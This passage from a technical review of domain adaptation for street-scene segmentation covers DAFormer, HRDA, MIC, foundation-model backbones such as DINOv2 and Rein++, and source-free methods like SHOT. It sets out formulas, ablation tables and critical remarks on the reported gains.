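DAFormer combines a teacher, class mixing and a transformer. Its encoder, MiT-B5, divides the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and produces features at four resolutions. The decoder converts the features at each resolution to 256 channels, enlarges them to the same size and stacks them. Parallel filters with different spacings then combine nearby and distant context. This decoder scored 68.3, compared with 67.0 for SegFormer's simpler decoder. A third decoder did slightly better than DAFormer's when trained on Cityscapes labels (78.0 against 77.6) but worse after adaptation (67.4 against 68.3), so a good supervised network isn't necessarily the best one to adapt.

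Rare classes caused trouble in early experiments. Depending on the random seed, the model began to learn bicycles at quite different times, and the later it started, the worse its final score. *DAFormer* attributes this to confirmation bias, because the teacher had already been labelling bicycles as something else. Its remedy, *rare-class sampling*, first picks a class c with probability

P(c) = exp((1 − f_c) / T) / Σ exp((1 − f_c′) / T)

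where f_c is the share of source pixels in class c, and then picks a random source image containing that class. The paper uses T = 0.01. If there were only three classes, covering 30%, 2% and 0.1% of pixels, their probabilities would be almost 0, 13% and 87%. The network would still see plenty of road, because nearly every image with a bicycle also contains road.

DAFormer also guards against forgetting. The network starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet and could recognise some trains early in training, but lost this ability within a few hundred steps as it adjusted to the game. The *feature-distance loss* compares the current features F of source images with those of the original ImageNet network:

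L_FD = average over object regions of ‖F_ImageNet(xₛ) − F(xₛ)‖₂

ImageNet mostly labels objects, so the loss leaves out regions such as road and sky. The loss raised the score by 3.5 points when restricted to objects, but by only 0.6 when applied to all regions.

The complete loss is L = L_S + L_T + λ_FD L_FD, with λ_FD = 0.005. A quality weight q multiplies the pseudo-label loss for each target image:

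q = (pixels with teacher confidence above 0.968) / (all pixels)

If 70% of the pixels in a 512 × 512 training crop exceed the threshold, q is 0.7 and the target loss is multiplied by 0.7. Early in training, when the teacher is mostly unsure, pseudo-labels therefore have little influence. But the same weight applies to every pixel in the image, so the wrong road label with a confidence of 0.6, which the basic procedure would ignore, also gets a weight of 0.7. The weight also grows with the teacher's confidence even when its accuracy doesn't improve.

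These are the cumulative gains from GTA5 to Cityscapes:

| Training | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Self-training with SegFormer | 51.8 |
| + gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | 58.2 |
| + rare-class sampling | 64.0 |
| + feature-distance loss | 66.2 |
| + slower teacher, no pseudo-labels at the image's top and bottom edges | 67.0 |
| + DAFormer decoder | 68.3 |

The largest gain in the table comes from starting training more slowly, which has nothing to do with domains. Rare-class sampling and the feature-distance loss don't need target images either. Without self-training, those two raised a source-only SegFormer from 45.6 to 50.7. Self-training then added 15.5 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the unlabelled photographs contributed than the 22.7-point gain from 45.6 to 68.3.

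DAFormer trains in 16 hours on one consumer graphics card, while ProDA takes several days on four data-centre cards. But with the older ResNet-101 network, DAFormer's training method scored 56.0, slightly below ProDA's 57.5, so its lead over ProDA depends on the transformer.

### HRDA: detail and context at the same time

Shrinking the images saves memory but blurs distant objects. Small crops at full resolution also save memory but lose the surroundings. In *HRDA*, Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2022) found that surroundings matter more for adaptation than for ordinary training. Cutting the crop to a quarter of the image height reduced the score by 39% when the model was adapted and by 14% when it was trained with target labels. Full resolution improved results on small objects but worsened them on some large areas, such as roads and pavements. They suggest that fine texture differs between the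 game and reality, so a blurrier image hides misleading detail.

HRDA uses two crops of 512 × 512 pixels. The *context crop* covers a 1024 × 1024 area at half resolution, and the *detail crop* covers a smaller area inside it at full resolution. The same network segments both, and a further output, the *scale attention* a, decides how much to trust each:

fused prediction = (1 − a) · context prediction + a · detail prediction

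If the context crop gives "pole" 0.4, the detail crop gives it 0.9, and a is 0.8, the fused prediction is 0.80. Outside the detail crop, a is 0. The loss on each domain is 0.9 times the loss of the fused prediction plus 0.1 times the loss of the detail prediction alone. To make pseudo-labels, the teacher slides the detail window over the whole context crop in overlapping steps and averages the results.

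| Version | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Detail crop only | 65.1 |
| Context crop only | 68.5 |
| Both, simple average | 67.5 |
| Both, learned attention | 71.5 |
| + overlapping windows for pseudo-labels | 72.4 |
| + separate loss on the detail crop | 73.8 |

Averaging the two crops was no better than using the context crop alone, so the benefit comes from learning which crop to rely on in each part of the image. Extra memory doesn't explain the benefit, because large full-resolution crops that used about the same amount of memory scored 70.0.

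However, HRDA is much too slow to use in a car. It processed 0.8 images per second on a 24 GB graphics card, whereas DAFormer processed 8.6 on a smaller one.

### MIC: guessing what is behind the mask

The interior of a pavement can look just like a road, and then only the kerb or the position in the scene tells them apart. Hoyer, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *MIC*, train the network to use such clues. MIC, short for masked image consistency, divides a target image into squares of 64 × 64 pixels and blanks out each with a probability of 70%. The student has to segment the whole scene, including the blank parts, while the teacher labels the complete image. The extra loss is the cross-entropy H between the two:

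L_M = q · H(student's prediction for the masked image, teacher's pseudo-label)

With DAFormer's components, the complete objective is

L = L_S + q L_T + q L_M + λ_FD L_FD

where L_T now stands for the target loss before weighting. In combination with HRDA, each of the first two losses also has its fused and detail parts. MIC reached 75.9 from GTA5 and 67.3 from SYNTHIA, compared with HRDA's 73.8 and 65.8. From Cityscapes to ACDC's bad-weather images, it scored 70.4 against 68.0.

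A separate test supports the explanation. Hoyer and colleagues hid 256 × 256 pixel squares from the trained models and scored only the predictions inside them. MIC reached 52.5 mIoU, while HRDA reached 22.8.

The ablations used the faster DAFormer, which MIC improved from 68.3 to 70.6. MIC scored 69.0 without the quality weight and 69.9 with the current network in place of the averaged teacher. Removing the masks but keeping the extra loss gave 50.6, far below the 68.3 without the extra loss. Hoyer and colleagues take this as proof of how much context matters. Confirmation bias may also contribute, since without masks the student sees nearly the same image as the teacher and is mostly trained to repeat predictions it already makes.

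MIC and HRDA can both be added to other methods. With ResNet-101, the scores from GTA5 to Cityscapes were:

| Base method | Alone | With HRDA | With MIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 44.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Adversarial training | 44.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| DACS | 53.9 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| DAFormer's training | 56.0 | 63.0 | 59.4 |

All three together scored 64.2 on this network, so changing the network accounts for 11.7 of the 75.9 points in MIC's headline result. The training methods also improved, since 64.2 is well above ProDA's 57.5.

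### Which classes gain

The table shows the IoU of selected classes from GTA5 to Cityscapes. The last three methods use a transformer, and MIC includes HRDA.

| Method | Road | Pavement | Fence | Traffic sign | Rider | Truck | Train | Mean of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBST | 91.8 | 53.5 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 16.0 | 45.9 |
| DACS | 89.9 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 52.8 | 35.8 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 52.1 |
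| ProDA | 87.8 | 56.0 | 44.8 | 53.5 | 39.2 | 45.5 | 1.0 | 57.5 |
| DAFormer | 95.7 | 70.2 | 48.1 | 59.4 | 44.7 | 74.5 | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| HRDA | 96.4 | 74.4 | 51.5 | 69.3 | 52.9 | 84.1 | 75.9 | 73.8 |
| MIC | 97.4 | 80.1 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 56.1 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 75.9 |

More than half of DAFormer's 10.8-point lead over ProDA comes from trains, trucks and buses. As expected, HRDA's gains include small objects such as signs. MIC's largest gain over HRDA is on pavements. Terrain (51.4), riders and fences remain the weakest classes.

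Some of the remaining errors come from concept shift. In GTA5, the label "bicycle" covers only the tyre and spokes of a wheel, while in Cityscapes it covers the whole wheel. DAFormer learned the GTA5 rule and leaves out the inside of wheels, which is an error under the Cityscapes labels.

The choice of source dataset also matters a lot. With SYNTHIA as the source, MIC's IoU was 7.8 for fences and 50.5 for pavements. CorDA, an older method that uses estimated depth, scored 61.6 on pavements.

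Relying on context can also mislead a model. When adapting from Cityscapes to Dark Zurich's night scenes, MIC raised the mean IoU from 55.9 to 60.2, but IoU fell from 75.5 to 64.2 for trucks and from 52.7 to 35.5 for traffic lights. Hoyer and colleagues mention the drop for trucks and suggest that the model may pick up false context for rare classes. Other networks miss cows on beaches because they rely on the same kind of correlation between an object and its usual surroundings. For a driving system, losing a third of the IoU on traffic lights at night could easily outweigh a better mean.

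Masking source images as well as target images improved adaptation from Cityscapes to ACDC, which have similar street layouts, but reduced the benefit of masking when the source was GTA5, whose layouts differ from the target's. A team can judge this similarity by looking at the images, without target labels.

### New training procedures in 2025 and 2026

*OMUDA* (Ou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps DAFormer's network and treats objects and background separately. It uses finer masks on objects than on background, preserves the distances and angles between ImageNet features of objects, and weights the pseudo-label loss by class. Added to DAFormer one at a time, these changes gained 1.0, 0.8 and 2.9 points. Together they raised the score from 68.3 to 72.0.

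The paper does not compare OMUDA with MIC or HRDA. On the same DAFormer network, MIC reached 70.6, about 1.4 points below OMUDA. OMUDA is still 1.8 points below HRDA and 3.9 below MIC with HRDA, though it avoids HRDA's slow inference. The benefit of separate masks for objects and background is also uncertain. With mask sizes of 32 and 64 pixels, separate masks scored 70.9, against 70.6 for random masks. They reached 72.0 only with the finer sizes of 16 and 32.

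OMUDA's introduction describes the class weights as reducing the influence of unreliable classes, but the formula gives a class more weight the more often its predictions disagree with the pseudo-labels. OMUDA is also sensitive to the weight of its feature loss. Halving the best value lowered the score by 1.9 points, whereas halving or doubling the corresponding weight in DAFormer lowered it by at most about half a point. A team without target labels can't search for the best value, so it may see little of OMUDA's gain.

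The other new procedure concerns class mixing, where DACS picks the classes to paste at random. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions*, train a second network to rank the classes according to the current state of training, and the ranking decides which half to paste. Since target labels are missing, the second network's reward for class c uses average features A:

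r_c = sim(A_c source, A_c target) + Σ over k ≠ c of [1 − sim(A_c target, A_k target)]

Here sim is cosine similarity. The reward is high for a class that looks similar in both domains and different from the other target classes. To stop easy classes from dominating, the objective weights each class by V_c^(−α), where V_c is its total expected reward. With α = 2, a class with half the expected reward of another gets four times the weight. The target averages rely on the model's own predictions, so if the model consistently labels pavements as road, the reward may not reveal the mistake.

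This method scored 72.9 mIoU on the ACDC test set, compared with 68.0 for HRDA and 70.4 for MIC. Most of that lead comes from Refign, the method Wang and colleagues built on, which corrects pseudo-labels with a clear-weather photograph of the same place. HRDA and MIC don't use these photographs. Refign with HRDA already scored 72.1 on the test set. The schedule added 0.8 points on the test set and 1.6 on the validation set, and the full method's lead over the next best was 0.2.

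On the older DeepLab-v2 network, the reported gain over Refign was 10.7 points on the test set but only 0.3 on the validation set. Refign's listed IoU for sky was 38.5 on the test set and 93.3 on the validation set, so the two methods may not have been tested under the same conditions. From GTA5 to Cityscapes, the learned ranking added 0.2 points to each of two existing methods. The ranking seems useful mainly in bad weather, if at all.

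Cheon and colleagues also try to improve on MIC. They argue that learning only from pixels with confident predictions exposes the student to too little of the target domain, so they use object outlines from SAM and class prototypes from DINOv3, two large pretrained models. Their method scored 1.3 points higher than MIC when adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes.

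## Starting from a large pretrained model

DAFormer, HRDA and MIC reached their best scores with a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose usual version has about 1.3 million labelled photographs. *Vision foundation models* learn from far larger collections. DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled images, and CLIP from pairs of images and captions. Before any adaptation, a segmentation model that starts from one of these networks can do much better on images of real streets than one that starts from an ImageNet network, so adaptation has less to add.

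### What pretraining contributes

*Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Englert, Piva and colleagues, 2024) combined DINOv2 with a simplified version of MIC's training method. The table compares the resulting models with MIC on the shift from GTA5 to Cityscapes. The ViT networks are plain vision transformers.

| Network | Pretraining | Source only | Adapted | Gain | Trained on Cityscapes labels |
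|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiT-B5 (MIC) | ImageNet | 47.3 | 75.9 | 28.6 | 80.8 |
| ViT-B | DINOv2 | 62.9 | 77.1 | 14.2 | 82.4 |
| ViT-L | DINOv2 | 68.7 | 79.0 | 10.3 | 83.4 |

MiT-B5 and ViT-B have about the same number of weights but different designs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. A further test does, by varying the pretraining within the same designs. With ImageNet pretraining, the adapted ViT-B scored 68.1 and the larger ViT-L scored 67.3. With DINOv2 pretraining, they scored 77.1 and 79.0, so only the DINOv2 models benefited from the larger size.

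This is likely because a foundation model has less to learn from the game. Its features already distinguish real cars from real roads, so training on game frames mostly has to teach it which features go with which label. If game cars and real cars have similar features, a class boundary learned from the game also works on real images. The domains can still differ in other ways. In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert and colleagues plotted DINOv2's features for whole images, and the synthetic and real datasets formed clearly separate groups.

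Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rein++*, tested this idea by freezing the backbone and training only the decoder on GTA5, so that the game's images could not change the backbone's features. With a DINOv2 ViT-L backbone, the model scored 68.1 on Cityscapes, while the earlier domain generalisation methods in the same comparison scored between 43.4 and 57.4. Those methods used smaller networks, so the lead mostly reflects the backbone. Frozen CLIP, another foundation model, scored 54.8, below the best of the earlier methods.

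Training all of DINOv2-L's weights on the game gave 65.7, less than freezing them, which suggests that fine-tuning damaged useful features. But with three other foundation models, CLIP, EVA-02 and RADIO, full fine-tuning beat freezing by 1.5 to 4.1 points.

### Rein's small trainable tokens

A frozen backbone can't adjust its features to street scenes, while full fine-tuning updates 304 million weights using about 25,000 game frames. As a compromise, Rein, the generalisation part of Rein++, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small learned correction to the features after each layer.

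DINOv2-L divides an image into patches and represents each by c = 1,024 numbers. Let f be the features of all patches after some layer. Rein gives this layer 100 trainable *tokens*, each also a list of 1,024 numbers, which form a matrix T. The correction then takes three steps:

1. Compare every patch with every token: S = softmax(f Tᵀ / √c).
2. Mix the tokens according to these similarities: Δ̄ = S (T W₁ + b₁).
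3. Compute the correction Δ = (Δ̄ + f) W₂ + b₂, and pass f + Δ to the next layer.

A patch's similarities to the tokens add up to 1, so the tokens would affect every patch equally strongly, even one whose features were already good. Rein therefore drops the first token after the softmax. If a patch has similarities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens, only the last two contribute, with a total weight of 0.3. The model can then learn to limit unnecessary changes by giving the first token more weight. Rein also feeds the tokens into the decoder, where they help represent individual objects.

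To reduce the number of trainable weights, Rein builds T as the product of a 100 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 1,024 matrix. This takes 17,984 numbers per layer instead of 102,400. All layers also share W₁ and W₂. The total is 2.99 million trainable weights, about 1% of the number in the backbone.

Rein raised DINOv2-L from 68.1 to 70.7 and CLIP from 54.8 to 62.4. Full fine-tuning fitted the game frames more closely than Rein did but scored lower on real streets, as one would expect from overfitting. Part of Rein's advantage may come from tuning, though, because Wei and colleagues chose the inner dimension of 16 after comparing scores on the real datasets. Other values gave between 68.9 and 69.5 on Cityscapes, so a team without target labels might gain about one point over the frozen model instead of 2.6. The average over three real datasets was less sensitive to this choice.

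### Rein++'s adaptation stage

For adaptation, Rein++ starts from the model trained on the game and keeps the backbone frozen. It continues to train the tokens and the decoder with pseudo-labels from an averaged teacher. The decoder, Mask2Former, makes this harder because it doesn't classify pixels one at a time. It outputs a list of masks with a class for each, and training became unstable when the team applied the usual loss for such masks to images mixed from both domains. They suspect that mixing cuts objects into pieces, which makes poor examples of whole masks. Rein++ therefore uses three signals from the target:

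- On mixed images, it converts the masks to pixel predictions and applies an ordinary pixel loss.
- On target images with hidden squares, as in MIC, it compares the student's masks and classes with the teacher's.
- It uses SAM 2, a foundation model that outlines objects without naming them. A separate module learns to assign classes to these outlines, and its predictions also serve as labels for the student.

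SAM 2 is needed only during training, so it doesn't slow down the finished model. These are the scores from GTA5 to Cityscapes:

| Backbone | Frozen | Rein, no target images | Rein++, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 54.8 | 62.4 | 72.0 |
| EVA-02-L | 62.2 | 67.8 | 76.7 |
| DINOv2-L | 68.1 | 70.7 | 76.9 |
| RADIO-Giant | 66.3 | 71.9 | 78.2 |

The paper's main scores, 71.9 without target images and 78.2 with them, are from RADIO-Giant, which has more than a billion weights. Adaptation helped every backbone, and CLIP, the weakest of them, gained the most.

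The results are less clear-cut for individual classes. Replacing the tokens with full fine-tuning lowered the adapted DINOv2-L's mean IoU from 76.9 to 71.5, but 3.4 of those 5.4 points came from bicycles alone, where IoU fell from 65.7 to 0.3. The adapted DINOv2-L also scored only 63.4 on pavements, compared with 80.1 for MIC, despite its higher mean.

On ACDC's bad-weather images, adaptation added very little. A Rein model trained on Cityscapes alone scored 77.6 on the test set, while the adapted versions scored 77.7 with DINOv2-L and 78.4 with the larger DINOv2-Giant. Rein, without any target images, already had most of the 8-point lead over MIC that Wei and colleagues emphasise.

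### The added-value study

Most adaptation papers use one synthetic source dataset. Englert and colleagues tested the effect of using more by training the same network, with a DINOv2-L backbone, on different combinations of labelled datasets. For each combination, they compared source-only training with VFM-UDA++, which uses a teacher, MIC's masking and a loss that keeps features close to the pretrained ones. The unlabelled target was Cityscapes.

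They also tested every model on WildDash2, a dataset none of the models had trained on, to see whether adapting to Cityscapes made them worse at handling other streets. UrbanSyn and SynScapes are two more synthetic street datasets.

| Labelled training data | Cityscapes, source only | Cityscapes, UDA | Difference | WildDash2, source only | WildDash2, UDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
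| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 | 67.2 | 70.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| BDD100K | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 | 73.9 | 74.7 |

Adding two more synthetic datasets reduced the gain from 8.0 points to 1.8, and with three varied real datasets the score fell by 0.3. The paper reports one score per setting with no measure of random variation, so that drop isn't evidence of harm. Still, labelled real images from other places did better than labelled game frames combined with unlabelled images from Cityscapes.

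Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the source-only score by 3.8 points but the adapted score by only 0.7. Englert and colleagues suggest that the unlabelled target images make training less sensitive to the choice of source data.

UDA improved the score on WildDash2 in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.5 points, so there was no sign of forgetting on that dataset. When the source is synthetic, this may be because training on any real photographs helps the model with other real photographs.

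Adding unlabelled images mostly didn't help. More Cityscapes images, or images from four other datasets, changed the Cityscapes score by −0.3 to +0.5 points with GTA5 alone or with the UrbanSyn combination, but with the SynScapes combination the wider pool raised it from 80.8 to 82.2. The training procedure mattered more than the number of images. The full method gained 8.0 points with GTA5, while the naive version with a single round of labelling gained 1.8.

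The last experiments added labels for 186 Cityscapes images, one sixteenth of the training set. After a first stage on other data, the models trained on these labels, either alone or together with the unlabelled images:

| First-stage labelled data | 186 labels, no UDA | 186 labels with UDA | All 2,975 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas, ACDC | 83.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

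With UDA, training on 186 labeled Cityscapes images worked as well as training on all 2,975. Labeling the other 2,789 takes more than 4,000 hours, at an hour and a half per image. But even without UDA, training on the same 186 images came within 2.1 points of the full set in one case and 1.2 in the other.

Here the WildDash2 scores did show some forgetting. For the model trained on three real datasets, fine-tuning on the 186 labels raised the Cityscapes score from 83.0 to 83.5 but lowered the WildDash2 score from 73.9 to 71.7. With UDA in both stages, the WildDash2 score ended at 73.8. Fine-tuning on a small labelled set from one place can therefore make a model generalize less well, and the unlabelled images seem to limit this loss, even though they come from the same place.

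### Other backbones and other tasks

Adaptation also helps better networks less in image classification. Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024), in *UDA-Bench*, reimplemented several adaptation methods in one framework, because the methods' original code gave different scores even with adaptation switched off. On the shift from photographs to clip art, the best method improved accuracy by 20% relative to source-only training with ResNet-50, but by only 7% with Swin, a newer transformer. Without adaptation, Swin classified 55.5% of the clip art correctly, slightly more than the best adapted ResNet-50. All the networks had the same ImageNet pretraining, so a better design alone can shrink the gain from adaptation.

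Unlabelled data again had limited value. In most tests, using a quarter of the target images gave an accuracy within one point of using them all. Doubling the labelled source data from half to all of it raised target accuracy by up to 10%. Kalluri and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to segmentation, but unlabelled data had similarly limited value in the street-scene results.

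Their tables also contain a clear case of negative transfer. The task was to recognise types of place in photographs from Asia after training on photographs from the United States. With an ImageNet backbone, source-only training reached 34.6% accuracy, while the four adaptation methods reached 26.9% to 33.0%. All four also did worse than source-only training with two other kinds of pretraining.

An adaptation method can also fail because it doesn't suit the backbone. Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, put older methods on EVA-02-CLIP, a large backbone trained partly on images and captions, without changing the methods' settings. Adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes gave these scores:

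| Method | MiT-B5, ImageNet | EVA-02-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 47.6 | 60.5 |
| AdaptSegNet | 47.5 | 59.5 |
| ADVENT | 47.1 | 59.2 |
| DACS | 60.3 | 70.3 |
| DAFormer | 67.6 | 68.0 |

DACS gained almost 10 points on the new backbone, while the two adversarial methods did slightly worse than no adaptation. DAFormer had beaten DACS by 7.3 points on MiT-B5 but fell behind it on EVA-02-CLIP. Schwonberg and colleagues suspect the cause is DAFormer's feature-distance loss, which was designed to preserve ImageNet features and was five to ten times higher with the new backbone. The 2024 experiments by Englert and colleagues are consistent with this, since adding the loss to their DINOv2 model lowered its score from 77.1 to 75.1. They also left out HRDA's separate detail crops, which didn't help either, and this made the ViT-B model 8.4 times as fast as MIC.

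Adaptation helped EVA-02-CLIP even less on a pure weather shift. Schwonberg and colleagues trained on ACDC's clear-weather images and adapted to images of the same places in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Source-only training scored 74.1 on the bad-weather images. DACS raised the score to 75.6, while the other three methods lowered it, with DAFormer scoring 70.3.

### Adaptation or domain generalisation

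Schwonberg and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Piva, de Geus and Dubbelman that UDA methods could outperform domain generalisation methods, even on domains neither had seen. Newer generalisation methods have narrowed the gap.

Schwonberg and colleagues trained models on GTA5, adapted them to Cityscapes, and tested them on Mapillary Vistas, BDD100K and ACDC. With EVA-02-CLIP, DACS averaged 64.6 on these datasets, and VLTSeg, a generalisation method that uses no target images, averaged 62.5. With ResNet-101, the order was reversed. DAFormer scored 48.4 on Mapillary Vistas, while CLOUDS, a generalisation method, scored 59.0. DAFormer was ahead only on Cityscapes, the adaptation target, with 57.9 against 55.7. CLOUDS also uses foundation models during training, so these results don't isolate the difference between UDA and generalisation.

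### Rarely worth it, or worth it as insurance

Englert and colleagues doubt that a few points of mIoU justify the extra complexity of UDA in autonomous driving. Labelled driving data are plentiful, and the team thinks large domain gaps with little labelled data are rare in mainstream driving. Simple fine-tuning should improve as pretrained models do. When scores are close, fine-tuning is also preferable because self-training makes a model's confidence a less reliable warning of failure.

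The same study also supports using UDA as a safeguard. The case for fine-tuning alone depends on the labelled data covering the target, which a team without target labels can't easily check. In the study, swapping one synthetic dataset for another lowered the source-only model's score by 3.8 points, and nothing in the source data would have shown in advance which combination was better. The adapted models scored about the same with both.

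Using UDA as a precaution makes sense only if it does little harm when it fails to help. In the added-value study, it never lowered results by more than 0.3 points. But it lowered them by up to 7.7 points on the Asian photographs and 3.8 on the weather shift, even with methods that work well on other benchmarks. The choice depends on how varied the labelled data are and on whether the method has worked with the same backbone on a similar shift. A team with several real, labelled street datasets should probably start with source-only training. UDA can help much more when a team has only one synthetic dataset. Hospitals may often be closer to this second case, since they can rarely pool as many labelled datasets as driving researchers can, but these experiments include no medical images.

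### SAM outlines and DINOv3 prototypes

A foundation model can also help during training without becoming part of the final network. In a May 2026 paper, Cheon and colleagues keep MIC's ImageNet backbone and use SAM and DINOv3 to improve the training signal.

SAM extends the pseudo-labels to pixels where the teacher's predictions are uncertain. The method first divides each target image into up to 1,000 small regions of similar colour, and SAM outlines an object from the centre of each. Within each object, the method checks the pixels where the teacher's highest class probability exceeds its second highest by more than 0.99. If these pixels all have the same class, the whole object gets that class. Otherwise, the object keeps its original pseudo-labels.

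Suppose SAM outlines a bus, and the teacher labels the windows and roof "bus" with high confidence but has low confidence in its label for an advert on the side. The rule then labels the advert "bus" too. If the teacher labels the whole vehicle "truck" with high confidence, the rule spreads the mistake.

DINOv3 supplies the class prototypes. The method runs the labelled game frames through DINOv3 and averages the features of all pixels in each class. These averages stay fixed, and a further loss pulls the student's features for each pixel towards the average for its class:

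L_proto = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(zᵢ · p_yᵢ / T) / Σ_c exp(zᵢ · p_c / T)]

Here zᵢ is the student's feature vector for pixel i, yᵢ its label or pseudo-label, p_c the prototype of class c, and T a constant that controls how strongly the loss separates the classes. The teacher's mistakes can't shift these prototypes, as they can in ProDA. The prototypes come entirely from game frames, so they work only to the extent that DINOv3 gives similar features to game objects and real ones, although Cheon and colleagues call them domain-agnostic.

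The method scored 77.4 when adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes. The advertised gain of 1.3 points is over another method, COPT. The gain over MIC is 1.5 points using MIC's published score and 2.2 using the team's own run of MIC. Of those 2.2 points, the prototypes added 1.0 and SAM added 1.2. Bicycle wheels are filled in more completely in the example images, so SAM's outlines may be correcting a little of the concept shift between the GTA5 and Cityscapes labels. Preparing the outlines took about seven seconds per image, or nearly six hours for the Cityscapes training set.

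The score is close to the 77.1 that DINOv2 reached with a ViT-B backbone and simpler training, and below the 79.0 it reached with ViT-L. Using foundation models only to support another network therefore makes most sense when a team has to keep its existing network.

### Mixing within one class

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, instead put DINOv3 inside MIC, as a ConvNeXt-Base backbone. This September 2026 paper deals with bad weather, where snow hides the difference between pavement and road, and fog the difference between sky and buildings. Its *intra-class mixing* (ICM) trains the network to recognise such surfaces despite changes in their appearance:

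1. Divide the image into 8 × 8 patches. For each of eight background classes, such as road, pavement and sky, find the patches that mostly contain it, using the teacher's labels for target images.
2. Score each patch by how close the teacher's two highest class probabilities are. Call the more doubtful half "hard" and the rest "easy".
3. Copy pixels from easy patches over hard patches of the same class, but only where both pixels have that class.
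4. Train the network to give the changed image the same labels as the original, and similar probabilities.

The labels don't change, because road replaces only road. When the team mixed different classes, the score fell below that of a model without mixing. But if the teacher mislabels snowy pavement as road, the method treats it as road too.

The table shows IoU for selected classes on the ACDC test set after adaptation from Cityscapes. WA2Net had the highest mean IoU of the earlier methods in the paper's comparison.

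| Method | Road | Pavement | Terrain | Sky | Traffic light | Person | Rider | Mean of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIC | 90.8 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 87.0 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 49.4 | 70.4 |
| WA2Net | 94.5 | 77.1 | 64.0 | 95.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 50.2 | 73.8 |
| ICM | 90.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 60.4 | 75.7 |

ICM is much better than WA2Net on pavements and riders but 18 points worse on sky. Mixing is probably not the cause, since Li and colleagues report that it considerably improved results on sky compared with MIC on the same DINOv3 backbone. MIC had confused sky with road in fog and snow. Li and colleagues also suspect that mixing helps less on very dark images, where sky and trees are hard to tell apart.

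Mixing alone added 1.3 to 2.0 points to MIC with DINOv3, so most of the 5.3-point lead over the original MIC comes from the backbone. With DAFormer, mixing raised the average over three runs from 62.6 to 64.5, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7. Choosing patches by the teacher's uncertainty instead of at random accounted for 0.6 of that 1.9-point gain, which is too little to be sure of. Li and colleagues call their result state of the art without comparing it to Rein++, which had already reached 77.7 with a larger backbone.

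### Whether the pretraining data already contain the target

Source-only training is supposed to use no information about the target, but a foundation model may have been pretrained on similar images. Schwonberg and colleagues avoided DINOv2 for this reason. They report that its developers used Cityscapes to select similar web images for pretraining. This did not expose DINOv2 to Cityscapes labels, but a "source-only" DINOv2 model may already be partly adapted to streets like those in Cityscapes. The added-value study uses DINOv2 and Cityscapes throughout, so it could underestimate what UDA would add for a target less similar to the pretraining images.

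The evidence is mixed on whether DINOv2's advantage comes from pretraining images selected to match Cityscapes. In the Rein++ experiments, adaptation added 8.9 points with EVA-02-L and 6.2 with DINOv2-L, and both ended at almost the same score. DINOv2 could have started higher because of those images or because it is simply a better backbone. However, frozen DINOv2-L beat HRDA without target images by 10.7 points on Cityscapes and 10.9 on BDD100K. If the advantage came mainly from the selected images, it should have been larger on Cityscapes.

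Pretraining on images similar to the target's can also help, even when none of the target's own images are included. Kalluri and colleagues pretrained one network on a million labelled images from ImageNet and another on a million from Places, a collection of scenes, after removing the images that Places shared with their place-recognition task. Without adaptation, the network pretrained on Places correctly classified 42.0% of the Asian photographs, compared with 34.6% for the one pretrained on ImageNet.

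This matters most for targets that are rare on the web. Hospital scans, for example, may resemble very little in DINOv2's pretraining data, so fine-tuning alone may not work as well on them as it did on Cityscapes. A fairer test would use images that can't be in the pretraining set, such as private scans or photographs taken after the model's release.

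## Adapting without the source data or during use

Almost all the adaptation methods described so far train on the labelled source images while learning from the target. Source-free adaptation does not use those images, often for privacy reasons. A company may also sell a model but keep its data, or the dataset may be too large to send conveniently. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, give the example of VisDA-C, a 7.9 GB image collection, and a ResNet-101 trained on it, which takes up 0.17 GB.

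A car may drive out of the rain into a tunnel and then into bright sunlight, too quickly for anyone to collect images of each setting and retrain the model. Test-time adaptation instead updates the model as the car drives.

### SHOT

Liang and colleagues' method, SHOT, splits the trained network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. It freezes the classifier and retrains the feature extractor on unlabelled target images. The classifier's weights still reflect which features went with which class in the source data, so the aim is to produce target features that fit those weights.

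A well-adapted model should be confident about each image without putting every image in the same class. SHOT therefore minimises an *information maximisation* loss,

L_IM = E[H(p(x))] − H(p̄)

where H is the entropy, p(x) are the class probabilities for image x, and p̄ is their average over all target images. Suppose there are five classes. A model that confidently puts every image in class 1 has a loss of 0, because both entropies are zero. A model that is just as confident but spreads the images evenly over the classes has a loss of −1.61, using natural logarithms. Plain entropy minimisation would rate the two models equally.

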